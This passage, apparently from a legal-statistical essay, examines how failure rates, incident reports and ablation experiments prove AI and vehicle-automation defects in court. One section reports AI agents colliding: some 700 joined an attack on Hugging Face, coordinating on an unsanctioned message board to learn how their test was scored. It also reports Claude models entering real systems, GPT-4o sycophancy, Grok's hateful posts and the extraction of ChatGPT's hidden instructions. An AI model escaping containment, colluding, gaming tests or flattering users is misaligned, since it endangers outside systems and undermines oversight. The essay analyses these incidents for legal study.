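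In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors a court can consider in judging whether a method is reliable: whether it can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether experts in the field generally accept it. The list is flexible, and a method can be reliable without satisfying every factor.

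A model judge can do well on testability, because the other side can run the same judge on the same outputs. The error rate needs more care, because an expert could truthfully tell a court that the program in the example above errs on only 0.1% of records, even though 95% of its flags are wrong. The court should ask for sensitivity, specificity and the share of flags that people confirmed, each with a confidence interval.

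Expert testimony must also fit the case. Bibas (2023) applied this requirement, along with qualification and reliability, to experts in Thomson Reuters' suit against Ross Intelligence. A grader validated on requests for bomb recipes may fit poorly in a case about lonely teenagers, whose conversations rarely contain anything so explicit.

Courts have so far dealt mostly with experts who used chatbots as assistants. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* contrasts *Matter of Weber* with *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), where a federal court in New York refused to exclude an expert who had written his report from decades of experience and then checked his findings with a language model. *Ferlito* is little help to an expert who uses a language model to label the outputs, because that expert has no failure rate without the model's labels.

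The opposing side will want to see the model judge's instructions. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), a magistrate judge in another case ordered a party to disclose its expert's AI prompts. The party objected on June 2, 2026, arguing that the order went beyond the rules on expert disclosure and that an agreement between the parties protected such research materials. That objection has some merit for exploratory prompts but very little for a model judge's final instructions, because they define a failure and nobody can evaluate the failure rate without them.

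### Proposed Rule 707

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would cover machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. If a human witness would have to satisfy Rule 702 to give the same evidence, the machine's output would have to meet that rule's reliability tests. The proposed text exempts "simple scientific instruments" (quoted in Harris, 2026, *Who Cross-Examines the Algorithm?*).

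The rule would matter if a claimant offered a model judge's labels without a witness to explain them. It would probably not apply to the harmful outputs themselves, because a claimant offers those to show what the chatbot wrote, not as an expert's opinion. An expert who relies on a model judge already has to satisfy Rule 702.

Harris asks whether a language model's output should be disqualified because its answers vary between runs. This variation shouldn't automatically disqualify the output, because an expert can measure it by having the model label the same outputs several times and reporting how many labels change.

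The proposed rule has stalled. The rules committee received more than 70 written comments and held two hearings, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant and that the committee planned a small conference on it for the fall. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* says that the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, found it too broad. In June 2026 the committee's parent body declined to recommend the rule for now and sent it back for further study. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

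### ChatGPT as a test for memorization

A federal court in San Francisco may soon decide, under the existing rule, whether to admit expert evidence that relies on a model judge. Authors are suing the AI companies Databricks and MosaicML over the use of Books3, a collection of pirated books. The plaintiffs' expert used a language model to test whether the defendants' AI had memorized their works and styles. Mealey's *Mosaic Copyright Defendants* (2026) reports that the companies argue that prompting ChatGPT and "parroting" its outputs does not make someone an expert. Mealey's *Authors* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs replied in August that the expert easily meets the low standard for admissibility and that using a language model for testing is no reason to exclude him.

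The companies' objection would be strong against an expert who simply asked ChatGPT whether a model had memorized a book, but weak against one who wrote a definition, compared ChatGPT's labels with human ones and reported the errors. The paper makes admissibility sound easier than it is, because since the 2023 amendment the party offering the expert's testimony has had to show that the method is reliable.

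The usefulness of the labels also depends on what the expert asked ChatGPT to label. A simple text comparison can find verbatim copying with almost no error, so using a model for this adds little except a new source of mistakes. Similarity of style requires judgment, but readers disagree about it, so any error rate is hard to establish. American copyright law also generally doesn't protect style.

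Judge Charles Breyer has not yet ruled on motions to exclude two witnesses, Shawn Shan and Mark Seeley. The court moved the hearing on those motions from October 30 to December 18, 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026).

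## Complaints, incident reports and recalls

Regulators and claimants usually have reports from users long before anyone draws a random sample or runs a controlled test. People report only the failures they notice and care enough about, so the reports are not a representative sample. They can still prove a lot, and American vehicle-safety investigations often start from them.

### Existence, recurrence and notice

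One authentic report proves that a failure can happen, and several from unconnected users prove that it recurs. Users can edit a screenshot or leave out the instructions that came before a harmful answer, so the company's own record of the conversation is better evidence.

Reports that reached the company before an injury can also prove notice, meaning that the company knew or should have known of the danger. Notice depends on what the reports described and when they arrived, not on what share of failures they cover. A company that received 50 complaints about wrong drug doses had notice, whether those were all the failures or one in a thousand.

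### Why reports rarely give a rate

If people use a system N times, it fails at a rate p, and users report a share r of the failures, the expected number of reports is N × p × r. An investigator who knows only the number of reports cannot work out the failure rate. Sixty reports could come from a million conversations with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, if users report 6% of failures. They could also come from 100 million conversations with a failure rate of 1 in a million, if users report 60%.

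The share of failures that users report is low when they do not recognize the failure, such as a plausible but wrong dose. It rises sharply after publicity, as it did when television showed a spinning X-car. One failure can also be counted several times, because it may produce a complaint, a news story and a lawyer's letter, and NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator, tells manufacturers to count these separately.

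Capture–recapture can give a rough estimate of the total number of failures from two overlapping lists of incidents. Suppose a company's complaint file has 200 incidents, a regulator's has 100, and 20 are in both. The company's file contains a fifth of the regulator's incidents, so if it contains a fifth of all incidents, the total is 1,000. The calculation assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. But the most serious or publicized failures tend to reach both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small.

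### Similar incidents in court

An American claimant who wants a jury to hear about other people's accidents must first persuade the judge that they were similar enough. In *Barker v. Deere & Co.* (1995), a tractor case, a federal appeals court held that other accidents are admissible as direct proof of a design defect only if they happened in "substantially similar" circumstances. Courts are usually less strict when the claimant offers the accidents only to prove notice, meaning that the company knew or should have known of the problem. The claimant's purpose also matters under the hearsay rule, which generally excludes out-of-court statements offered to prove what they assert. A claimant can use a complaint to show what the company had read, but may need the user to testify to prove that the failure happened as described.

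The test does not require identical accidents. *Adams v. Toyota Motor Corp.* (2017) concerned a 1996 Camry that sped into another car in Minnesota. The appeals court upheld the trial judge's decision to let other Camry owners testify about unexpected acceleration.

Two incidents should count as similar if they share the conditions that the claimant blames for the failure. If the claim is that safeguards weaken in very long conversations, another long conversation about suicide with the same version is similar, even if the users discussed different problems. A short exchange with an earlier version is much weaker evidence of that defect, though it may still prove that the chatbot company had notice. The company will argue that no two conversations are alike, but accepting that argument would prevent claimants from ever using another incident involving a stochastic system.

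A judge should also ask how the claimant found the similar incidents. Five close matches from a file of ten complaints suggest a common problem, but five from a file of 500,000 may have turned up only because the claimant searched so many.

### *Matrixx* and statistical significance

In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered whether a company can disregard reports of adverse events because there are too few to be statistically significant. Matrixx sold Zicam, a cold remedy that accounted for about 70% of its sales. Doctors had told the company about patients who lost their sense of smell after using Zicam, and researchers prepared a conference presentation that described one such patient and mentioned ten others. Matrixx refused to let the researchers use its name or the product's. Investors sued for securities fraud, alleging that the company had forecast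 strong growth while concealing the reports.

Matrixx argued that the reports could not matter to investors unless they showed a statistically significant increase in risk. The Court unanimously rejected this rule, reasoning that doctors and regulators often act on weaker evidence, so a reasonable investor might too. But it also required "something more" than the mere existence of reports, which can come from their source, content and context. In this case, that included the doctors' expertise and earlier research linking zinc in the nose to loss of smell.

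The decision concerned what investors can allege in a complaint, so claimants stretch it when they cite it as authority on how to prove that a product caused an injury. Colds can cause loss of smell, so some Zicam users would have lost it anyway. Reports of suicides among chatbot users have the same weakness, because some people in any large group die by suicide. A report of what the chatbot wrote avoids this weakness, because no background rate is needed to show that a message urging suicide came from the chatbot. The message's effect on the reader is still open to dispute.

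### Waymo and stopped school buses

The investigation of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, began with a single news report that a car had driven around a school bus in Atlanta on September 22, 2025, while children were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the inquiry on October 17, gave an estimated fleet size of 2,000. The agency reasonably judged that similar earlier incidents were likely, because Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July and was adding about two million a week.

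More reports soon followed from schools in Austin, Texas, which documented 19 violations, and Atlanta, which documented six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles, so its count depends less on witnesses complaining. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving at school pickup and drop-off times. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, emailed the company to ask whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall.

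On December 3, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). That count is the right denominator for a failure rate, since miles driven on a highway at midnight don't test how a vehicle behaves around school buses.

A week later Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explained that a software release from August 20, which most cars received in mid-September, had changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After the update, some cars that had stopped for a school bus wrongly classified themselves as blocking it and drove on. Waymo knew of 12 related citations, from September 25 to November 14, and no collisions. It had installed a fix on every car between November 5 and 17, so the recall required no further repair.

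Violations continued. Education Week (2026) reported that Austin had documented 23 incidents by January 23, 2026, when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one incident, on January 12. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote human assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

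That incident does not fit the cause given in the recall, because the car had stopped correctly and a person gave it the wrong answer. It is therefore weak evidence that the software fix failed, and better evidence against Waymo's service as a whole, which includes the remote staff. The five other vehicles show that human drivers break this rule too, but observations from one street on one morning can't establish whether they break it more or less often than Waymo's cars.

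On November 6, 2026, NHTSA replaced its first inquiry with a recall query, which examines whether a fix was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of those Waymo owns, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. The agency said that most of the incidents it had identified came after November 17, 2025. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

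A majority of incidents after the fix doesn't show that the fix failed, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks between the software's wide release and the end of the fix, and 30 in the next 35 school weeks. Then 60% of the incidents came after the fix, but the weekly number fell from 2.2 to 0.9. If the fleet drove more miles per week in the later period, the rate per mile fell further. These figures would show that the fix helped but was incomplete.

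Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The 12 earlier citations came at a rate of about 1.7 a week. If there were about 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November, the same rate would have produced about 34 more. By the rule of three, a count of zero over that period puts the upper limit on the new rate at 0.15 a week, less than a tenth of the earlier rate. This is strong evidence of improvement if Waymo's statement is complete and the police and schools issued citations as readily as before. NHTSA could use bus camera footage to check the second condition.

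In a private lawsuit, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally stops a claimant from using a later repair to prove that the earlier product was defective. It does not exclude evidence of failures that continue after the repair.

### Tesla and traffic rules

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and changes lanes, but a human driver must supervise it. On October 7, 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into FSD, citing 44 complaints and 14 crash or media reports (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). These 58 reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most of the reports concerned cars that ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes.

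Dividing 58 reports by the estimated 2,882,566 vehicles gives about one report per 50,000 vehicles, but this is not a useful failure rate. A car that can run FSD may seldom use it. A supervising driver may also brake in time and never report the incident, so the regulator hears about fewer failures when drivers supervise well.

The agency had better evidence that the failure was repeatable, because several of the incidents had happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. The file contained 25 reports about red lights. If these were separate incidents scattered at random over the roughly 300,000 US intersections with traffic lights, the probability that any two shared an intersection would be only about 0.1%. Busy intersections attract more incidents, so the true probability is higher, but a cluster still suggests that something about the place triggers the failure, much as a particular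 prompt can make a language model fail every time. Tesla has since acted to fix the problem in Joppa, but this is not evidence that it fixed the problem at other intersections with the same layout.

By December 3, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla for the miles driven each month with FSD on and off, the software version in each incident, and the effect of every relevant update. With those answers, the agency could calculate an incident rate for each version and see whether it fell after an update.

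NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) records that Tesla had searched its files for words that might describe a traffic violation and still had 8,313 records to read, at about 300 a day. Tesla expected to answer the detailed questions for ten incidents a week. If only 2% of the records were relevant, those answers would take about four months. The agency extended the deadline for most of the questions, including the one about mileage, to February 23, 2026. According to Electrek, the inquiry was still open later that year when the agency upgraded a separate investigation of how FSD performs in glare and other poor visibility.

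Tesla's crash reports may also be incomplete. A federal order requires car companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving within one or five days of learning of them. Neowin's *NHTSA opens fresh investigation into Tesla over handling of Autopilot and FSD* describes reports that arrived months late. Tesla blamed a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA (2025) followed with an audit to check whether reports were still missing. Late reports make the most recent version look safer in a before-and-after comparison, because its crashes are not yet in the file. Hill and Parkinson (2026) note in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that redactions in the federal records further limit what outsiders can learn.

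The regulator has no fixed number of reports that triggers action, as the main steps in these cases and a newer petition show.

| Date | Step | Reports | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 7, 2025 | Tesla FSD inquiry opens | 58 | 2,882,566 |
| Oct 17, 2025 | Waymo inquiry opens | 1 | 2,000 |
| Dec 10, 2025 | Waymo recall | 12 citations | 3,067 |
| Oct 9, 2026 | Review of petition on Tesla robotaxis opens | 4 | 1,000 |
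| Nov 6, 2026 | Waymo recall query opens | Confidential | 2,895 |

The petition in NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) included three video links. A low threshold for opening an investigation is reasonable, because an investigation that finds nothing does far less harm than a missed defect that kills a child. But with a low threshold, the opening of an investigation does not prove that a defect exists.

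### AI agents that entered outside systems

In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test broke into computers that were not part of the test. The investigators had fewer events to study than NHTSA did, but they could examine the agents' reasoning.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

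These figures rule out the explanation that only one agent failed, but they don't represent 700 independent failures, because the agents were in contact. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the agents would give a group of 1,200 a design effect of about 121, so the group would provide only as much information as about ten independent agents. To learn how often such a test goes wrong, an investigator would have to repeat the whole test many times with the agents properly sealed off.

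Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic looked for a pattern in the models' behavior instead of calculating a rate. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

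Shared reasoning is good evidence that the incidents have a common cause. Four cases may be enough to identify that cause, but not to estimate how common it is. The relevant denominator is the number of tests in which a model could reach the internet and had reason to notice that it could. The tendency could be much more common than the incidents, because the same recklessness in a properly sealed test would have harmed nobody and might have gone unnoticed.

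Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September. This makes it less likely that a fault specific to one developer explains all the incidents. But the first disclosures may also have prompted other companies to search their records, so the series of reports may partly reflect increased detection.

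### California's complaint against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

The state can make this argument without a failure rate. If it can prove that a careful company would have expected agents to escape and could have contained them, one escape is enough to show the consequences. But the attack alone does not prove that the safeguards were inadequate, because even good safeguards sometimes fail. The state's case will be stronger if it has evidence from before July, such as smaller escapes or warnings from staff. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot", but that helps to prove notice only for later events.

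METR's finding about the message board may be more useful to the state than the break-in. If 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated could communicate, the isolation had failed on a large scale, regardless of what they did next.

### Reporting duties and the number of uses

Laws that require AI companies to report incidents could spare claimants much of this work. The EU's AI Act has two relevant sets of duties. Under the first, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay since August 2025. For models already on the market by then, developers have until August 2027 to comply. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

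The second set covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their providers will have to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them, and the systems will have to record events automatically. Providers and the organizations that use the systems will generally have to keep these logs for at least six months. The 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Most general chatbots are not high-risk systems under the Act.

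| Law | In force | What the company reports | Number of uses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Since August 2025 | Serious incidents | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Serious incidents | No, but the logs could supply it |
| California SB 53, frontier models | Since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | No |
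| California SB 243, companion chatbots | Annual reports from July 2027 | Number of referrals to crisis services | No |
| New York RAISE Act, frontier models | From January 2027 | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | No |

California's SB 53 shortens the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Its narrow definition of a critical safety incident covers catastrophic harm, loss of control or theft of a model that leads to death or injury, and some cases where a model deceives its developer. The definition would usually exclude a suicide after a conversation with a chatbot, and it might exclude a break-in that injures nobody.

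SB 243 comes closest to requiring a statistic, but the number of crisis referrals is hard to interpret without the number of conversations. A rise from 10,000 to 20,000 could mean that more users were in crisis, that the chatbot recognized them more often, or that it had twice as many users. The count also omits conversations in which the chatbot should have made a referral but did not.

The EU goes a little further in its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, asking companies to include related patterns in their incident reports, such as aggregate data on near misses. A regulator that wants a rate still has to ask for the denominator, as NHTSA did when it asked Tesla for monthly mileage. The equivalent for a chatbot is the number of monthly conversations by version and broad topic, which a company can publish without revealing what any user wrote.

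## Evidence of cause: from a failure rate to a faulty component and to one injury

A high failure rate or a run of similar incidents shows that something is wrong with a system but doesn't identify the cause. To find the cause, an investigator usually has to send the same prompts to two versions of the system that differ in one component and compare their failure rates. These rates can also help show whether the defect caused a particular person's injury, although courts and philosophers disagree about how much statistics can prove in an individual case.

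### Changing one component

An experiment can test whether a component causes the failures by changing only that component. The component might be the model version, the hidden instructions, a safety filter or a setting such as the temperature. Logs alone are a poor substitute, because users who turn a filter off probably ask different questions from users who leave it on.

Suppose an investigator draws 5,000 prompts at random from the questions users ask a chatbot about medicines, and sends each one once with the safety filter on and once with it off. With the filter, 20 outputs are harmful (0.4%). Without it, 50 are (1.0%). The test of the difference has three steps:

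1. The difference is 1.0% − 0.4% = 0.6 percentage points.
2. If the filter had no effect, the best estimate of the common failure rate would be 70 in 10,000, or 0.7%. The standard error of the difference would then be √(2 × 0.007 × 0.993/5,000), or about 0.17 points.
3. The observed difference is 3.6 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.0003.

The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.3 to 0.9 points, so chance is a poor explanation. Hard prompts can't explain the difference either, because both versions received the same ones. With 500 prompts instead of 5,000, the expected counts would be 2 and 5, and chance could easily produce that gap.

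This calculation treats the two sets of outputs as unrelated. McNemar's test uses the pairing by counting only the prompts whose result changed. If 10 prompts failed both times, then 40 failed only without the filter and 10 only with it. If the filter had no effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 40 to 10 would be about 2 in 100,000.

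A filter that only reads finished answers allows an even better test, in which the investigator runs the filter on the unfiltered version's saved outputs and counts how many of the 50 harmful ones it blocks. If it blocks 30, chance differences between samples cannot explain the result, because the same outputs are used with and without the filter. This test does not work for a new model or new instructions, because they change how the system writes the answer.

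The result is more convincing if undoing the change reverses it. Doctors sometimes stop a suspected drug to see whether the symptoms go away, then restart it to see whether they return. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) cites *Westberry v. Gislaved Gummi* (1999), in which an appeals court accepted expert testimony about the cause of a worker's sinus disease. The expert relied partly on tests of this kind and had no epidemiological studies. With a chatbot, an investigator can run the same kind of test repeatedly by switching the filter off and on.

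Changing one component at a time can miss a defect that appears only when two components are combined. Suppose adding either new instructions or a new memory feature leaves the failure rate at 0.4%, but adding both raises it to 1.0%. Testing each addition separately would clear both, so the investigator should test all four combinations. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, explains that if two factors together raise a rate by more than the sum of their separate effects, they must have acted jointly in at least some cases. The developer chose both components, so a claimant loses little by blaming the combination.

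### What the safer version costs

The same comparison supports a claim that a safer design was available. That claim is particularly strong if the company had already built the filter and turned it off, because the company would struggle to argue that its own filter was impractical. Without evidence of an alternative, a design claim can fail early, as one did in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Felicia Garza, et al* (2011). Leonel Garza's family blamed the painkiller Vioxx for his fatal heart attack, and an intermediate court rejected their design claim because they had too little evidence of a safer alternative. Their claim about inadequate warnings went on to the Supreme Court of Texas.

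The investigator also has to measure how many harmless answers the filter blocks. If it blocks 2% of the 4,950 harmless answers the unfiltered version gave, it withholds 99 of them to stop 30 harmful ones. Most filters have an adjustable cutoff, and a claimant should look for a better setting. A setting that stopped 24 harmful answers and withheld only 20 harmless ones would be easier to defend in court, even though it leaves a failure rate of 0.52%.

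Some wrong refusals are themselves dangerous. A parent who asks how much paracetamol is toxic because a child has just swallowed some needs an answer at once. If 5 of the 99 refusals were of this kind, the filtered version would have 25 failures instead of 20, and the ratio of the two failure rates would fall from 2.5 to 2. That difference could decide an individual claim under a rule that some American courts apply.

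### OpenAI's withdrawn update

Real updates sometimes resemble these experiments. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the hidden instructions late that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

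OpenAI did not measure sycophancy before the release. Its standard tests generally had good results, and users seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given a new version with those of other users. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions. Neither of its two public accounts gives a rate of sycophantic answers for any version.

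OpenAI's explanation of why GPT‑4o became sycophantic is an informed opinion. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account, it gave an "early assessment" that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had combined to cause the problem. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought the changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It had also seen the memory feature make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

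The fixes do not identify the cause either, because OpenAI changed the instructions and the model within about a day of each other. According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked ChatGPT into revealing its hidden instructions before and after the withdrawal, and compared the two versions to look for the cause. But some of the differences may have come from OpenAI's Sunday night repair, and a model asked for its instructions can make them up.

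OpenAI could separate the effect of the new model from that of the new instructions by sending the same prompts to the old and new models, each with the old and new instructions. A claimant may be able to use OpenAI's A/B test instead, at lower cost. The test didn't measure sycophancy, but if OpenAI assigned users to groups at random, as companies normally do, and kept the conversations, reviewers could label the saved answers for sycophancy and compare the two groups.

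### Three lines in Grok's instructions

xAI came closer to identifying a component. On July 8, 2025, its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on X. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said that an update the night before had added some outdated instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. The company had run "multiple ablations and experiments" (an ablation removes one part of a system to see what changes) and blamed three lines. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging.

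This is the right kind of experiment, and the explanation is plausible, since a chatbot instructed to match the tone of a hateful thread will probably write something hateful. But the quoted statement omits the failure rates, the number of prompts, and whether one line alone was enough to cause the posts. Each of the three lines can be present or absent, so there are eight combinations to test. Running 5,000 prompts on each would take 40,000 draws, which is a small job for an AI company.

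The missing numbers matter because xAI had an interest in finding a cause it could delete. Elon Musk, who runs the company, had said on July 9 that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". That is consistent with xAI's explanation if the three lines made Grok compliant. But if training made it compliant and the lines only brought this out, removing them left part of the defect in place, and a different instruction or a persistent user could trigger it again. Failure rates with and without the lines, on prompts designed to provoke Grok, would show how much of the problem remained.

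Occasionally an instruction is enough to explain a failure without statistical evidence. In February 2025, users found that Grok's instructions, which xAI makes public, included one to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reports that xAI blamed an employee and removed the line. Such a line would clearly bias Grok's answers, but only repeated sampling could show how often it did.

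### Later fixes as evidence

Rule 407 generally bars a claimant from using a company's later repairs to prove a defect, negligence or the need for a warning. The rule is meant to stop companies from delaying repairs for fear that the repairs will be used against them in court. The judge can admit evidence of a repair for another purpose, such as showing that a precaution was feasible, but the company can usually keep it out by conceding that point.

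The rule covers only measures taken after the injury, so it would apply to the GPT-4o withdrawal if the plaintiff was harmed on April 26, but not if another version harmed the plaintiff that June. Many federal courts don't apply the rule to a company's investigation, which they treat as separate from the repair, so a jury might hear about xAI's experiments but not that xAI deleted the lines. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's highest court held that the state's version of the rule does not apply to strict liability claims, which is important because many AI companies are based there.

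A claimant against OpenAI might not need evidence that the company withdrew the update. ChatGPT had used the safer version until April 24, so that version existed before the injury. An expert could compare it with the update without mentioning that OpenAI went back to it.

Fixes are also weaker evidence than experiments, because companies improve things that were not defective and often change several components at once. Publicity also changes what users ask. After Grok made headlines, many people probably tried to provoke it, so failure rates logged before and after the fix would not be comparable. Sending the same saved prompts to both versions avoids this problem.

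### From two rates to one claimant

Suppose a court accepts that removing the filter was a defect, and a claimant proves that the unfiltered chatbot gave them an answer with a dangerous dose. The company can reply that the filtered version also sometimes fails, so the claimant might have received a harmful answer anyway.

The two failure rates give a first estimate of how likely that is. Let R₁ be the rate with the defect and R₀ the rate without it. In 10,000 conversations the unfiltered chatbot gives 100 harmful answers, and the filtered one gives 40. The excess is 60, so the defect accounts for 60 of the 100. In general, the share due to the defect is (R₁ − R₀)/R₁. Dividing the top and bottom by R₀ gives

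probability of causation = (RR − 1)/RR,

where RR, the relative risk, is R₁/R₀. Here RR is 2.5 and the probability is 1.5/2.5, or 60%. The estimate is less precise than it looks. With 5,000 prompts per version, the 95% interval for RR runs from about 1.5 to 4.2, which corresponds to a probability of causation between 33% and 76%.

The formula assumes that the experiment was sound and that the claimant resembles the users whose prompts were tested. It also assumes that the 40 people whom the filtered chatbot would have harmed are among the 100 whom the unfiltered one harmed. If they were 40 other people, the defect would have caused all 100 injuries. The two rates are compatible with either extreme, so 60% is a minimum. Höfler notes that Robins and Greenland worked out such upper and lower limits in 1989.

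Suppose the defect was in the instructions, and every prompt failed 1.0% of the time with the faulty instructions and 0.4% with the correct ones. The difference is 60% of the faulty version's failure rate, and that figure is a fairer measure of what the developer's mistake added than the higher one. The higher figure can seem natural for a stochastic system because the correct version would have produced a new draw, which would have been harmless 99.6% of the time. The claimant could therefore argue that the faulty instructions almost certainly caused the harm. But a new draw from the faulty version would also have been harmless 99% of the time, so the claimant would be counting ordinary luck as an effect of the defect.

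### The doubled-risk rule

The probability of causation exceeds 50% only if the relative risk (RR) exceeds 2. Some American courts have made this threshold a legal rule. In an early example, *Cook v. United States* (1982), a California judge applied it to a nerve disease among people vaccinated against swine flu. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* quotes the case.

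The best-known statement of the doubled-risk test is in the Ninth Circuit's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1995), decided after the Supreme Court sent the case back. Two children were born with limb defects after their mothers took Bendectin, a morning sickness drug. Such defects occur in about one birth in 1,000 without the drug, so the court required evidence of more than two in 1,000 with it. None of the plaintiffs' experts claimed that the drug more than doubled the risk, and the court excluded their testimony. It added that a relative risk below 2 "actually tends to disprove legal causation".

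The Supreme Court of Texas took a similar approach in *Havner* (1997), another Bendectin case. It gave the example of a disease that affects 6 people in 1,000 without a drug. If 9 in 1,000 users of the drug get the disease, six of the nine would have had it anyway. The drug becomes the more likely cause in any one case only when the figure exceeds 12. The court denied in *Havner* that a relative risk of 2.0 was a "litmus test", but explained in *Garza* that it had meant only that a doubled risk might not be enough. A claimant who relies on epidemiology must have at least two sound studies showing a statistically significant doubling of risk, must resemble the people studied, and must exclude other plausible causes with reasonable certainty. Garza's family did not meet these requirements and received nothing, although a jury had awarded them $7 million in compensation.

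The filter example might pass or fail in Texas, depending on what "statistically significant doubling" means. The estimate is above 2, and its interval excludes 1 but includes 2. The investigator would need about 27,000 prompts to raise the lower limit to 2.

The rule also produces abrupt results. The safer version fails 0.4% of the time throughout this table, and every claimant can prove everything except which cause was responsible.

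| Rate with the defect | RR | Probability of causation | Harmful answers per 10,000 | Due to the defect | Claimants who win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 1.5 | 33% | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.8% | 2 | 50% | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| 1.0% | 2.5 | 60% | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| 2.0% | 5 | 80% | 200 | 160 | 200 |

A company that exactly doubles its failure rate pays nothing, but any further increase makes it pay for every harmful answer, including those its safer version would also have given. The Ninth Circuit admitted in a footnote that this would produce unjust results in both directions and left the matter to the states. A court could soften the effect by awarding each claimant 60% of their loss, or by making the company disprove causation, as in the second stage of *Teamsters*.

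Epidemiologists also object that the formula counts only injuries that would never have happened without the defect. The law holds a defendant responsible for hastening an injury as well. Höfler calls it a common fallacy to treat the formula's result as the probability of causation in this wider sense. Suppose ten users of a defective companion chatbot die by suicide during a study, when four would have been expected. If the chatbot hastened the deaths of two of the four who would have died anyway, it contributed to eight of the ten deaths, but the formula still gives 60%.

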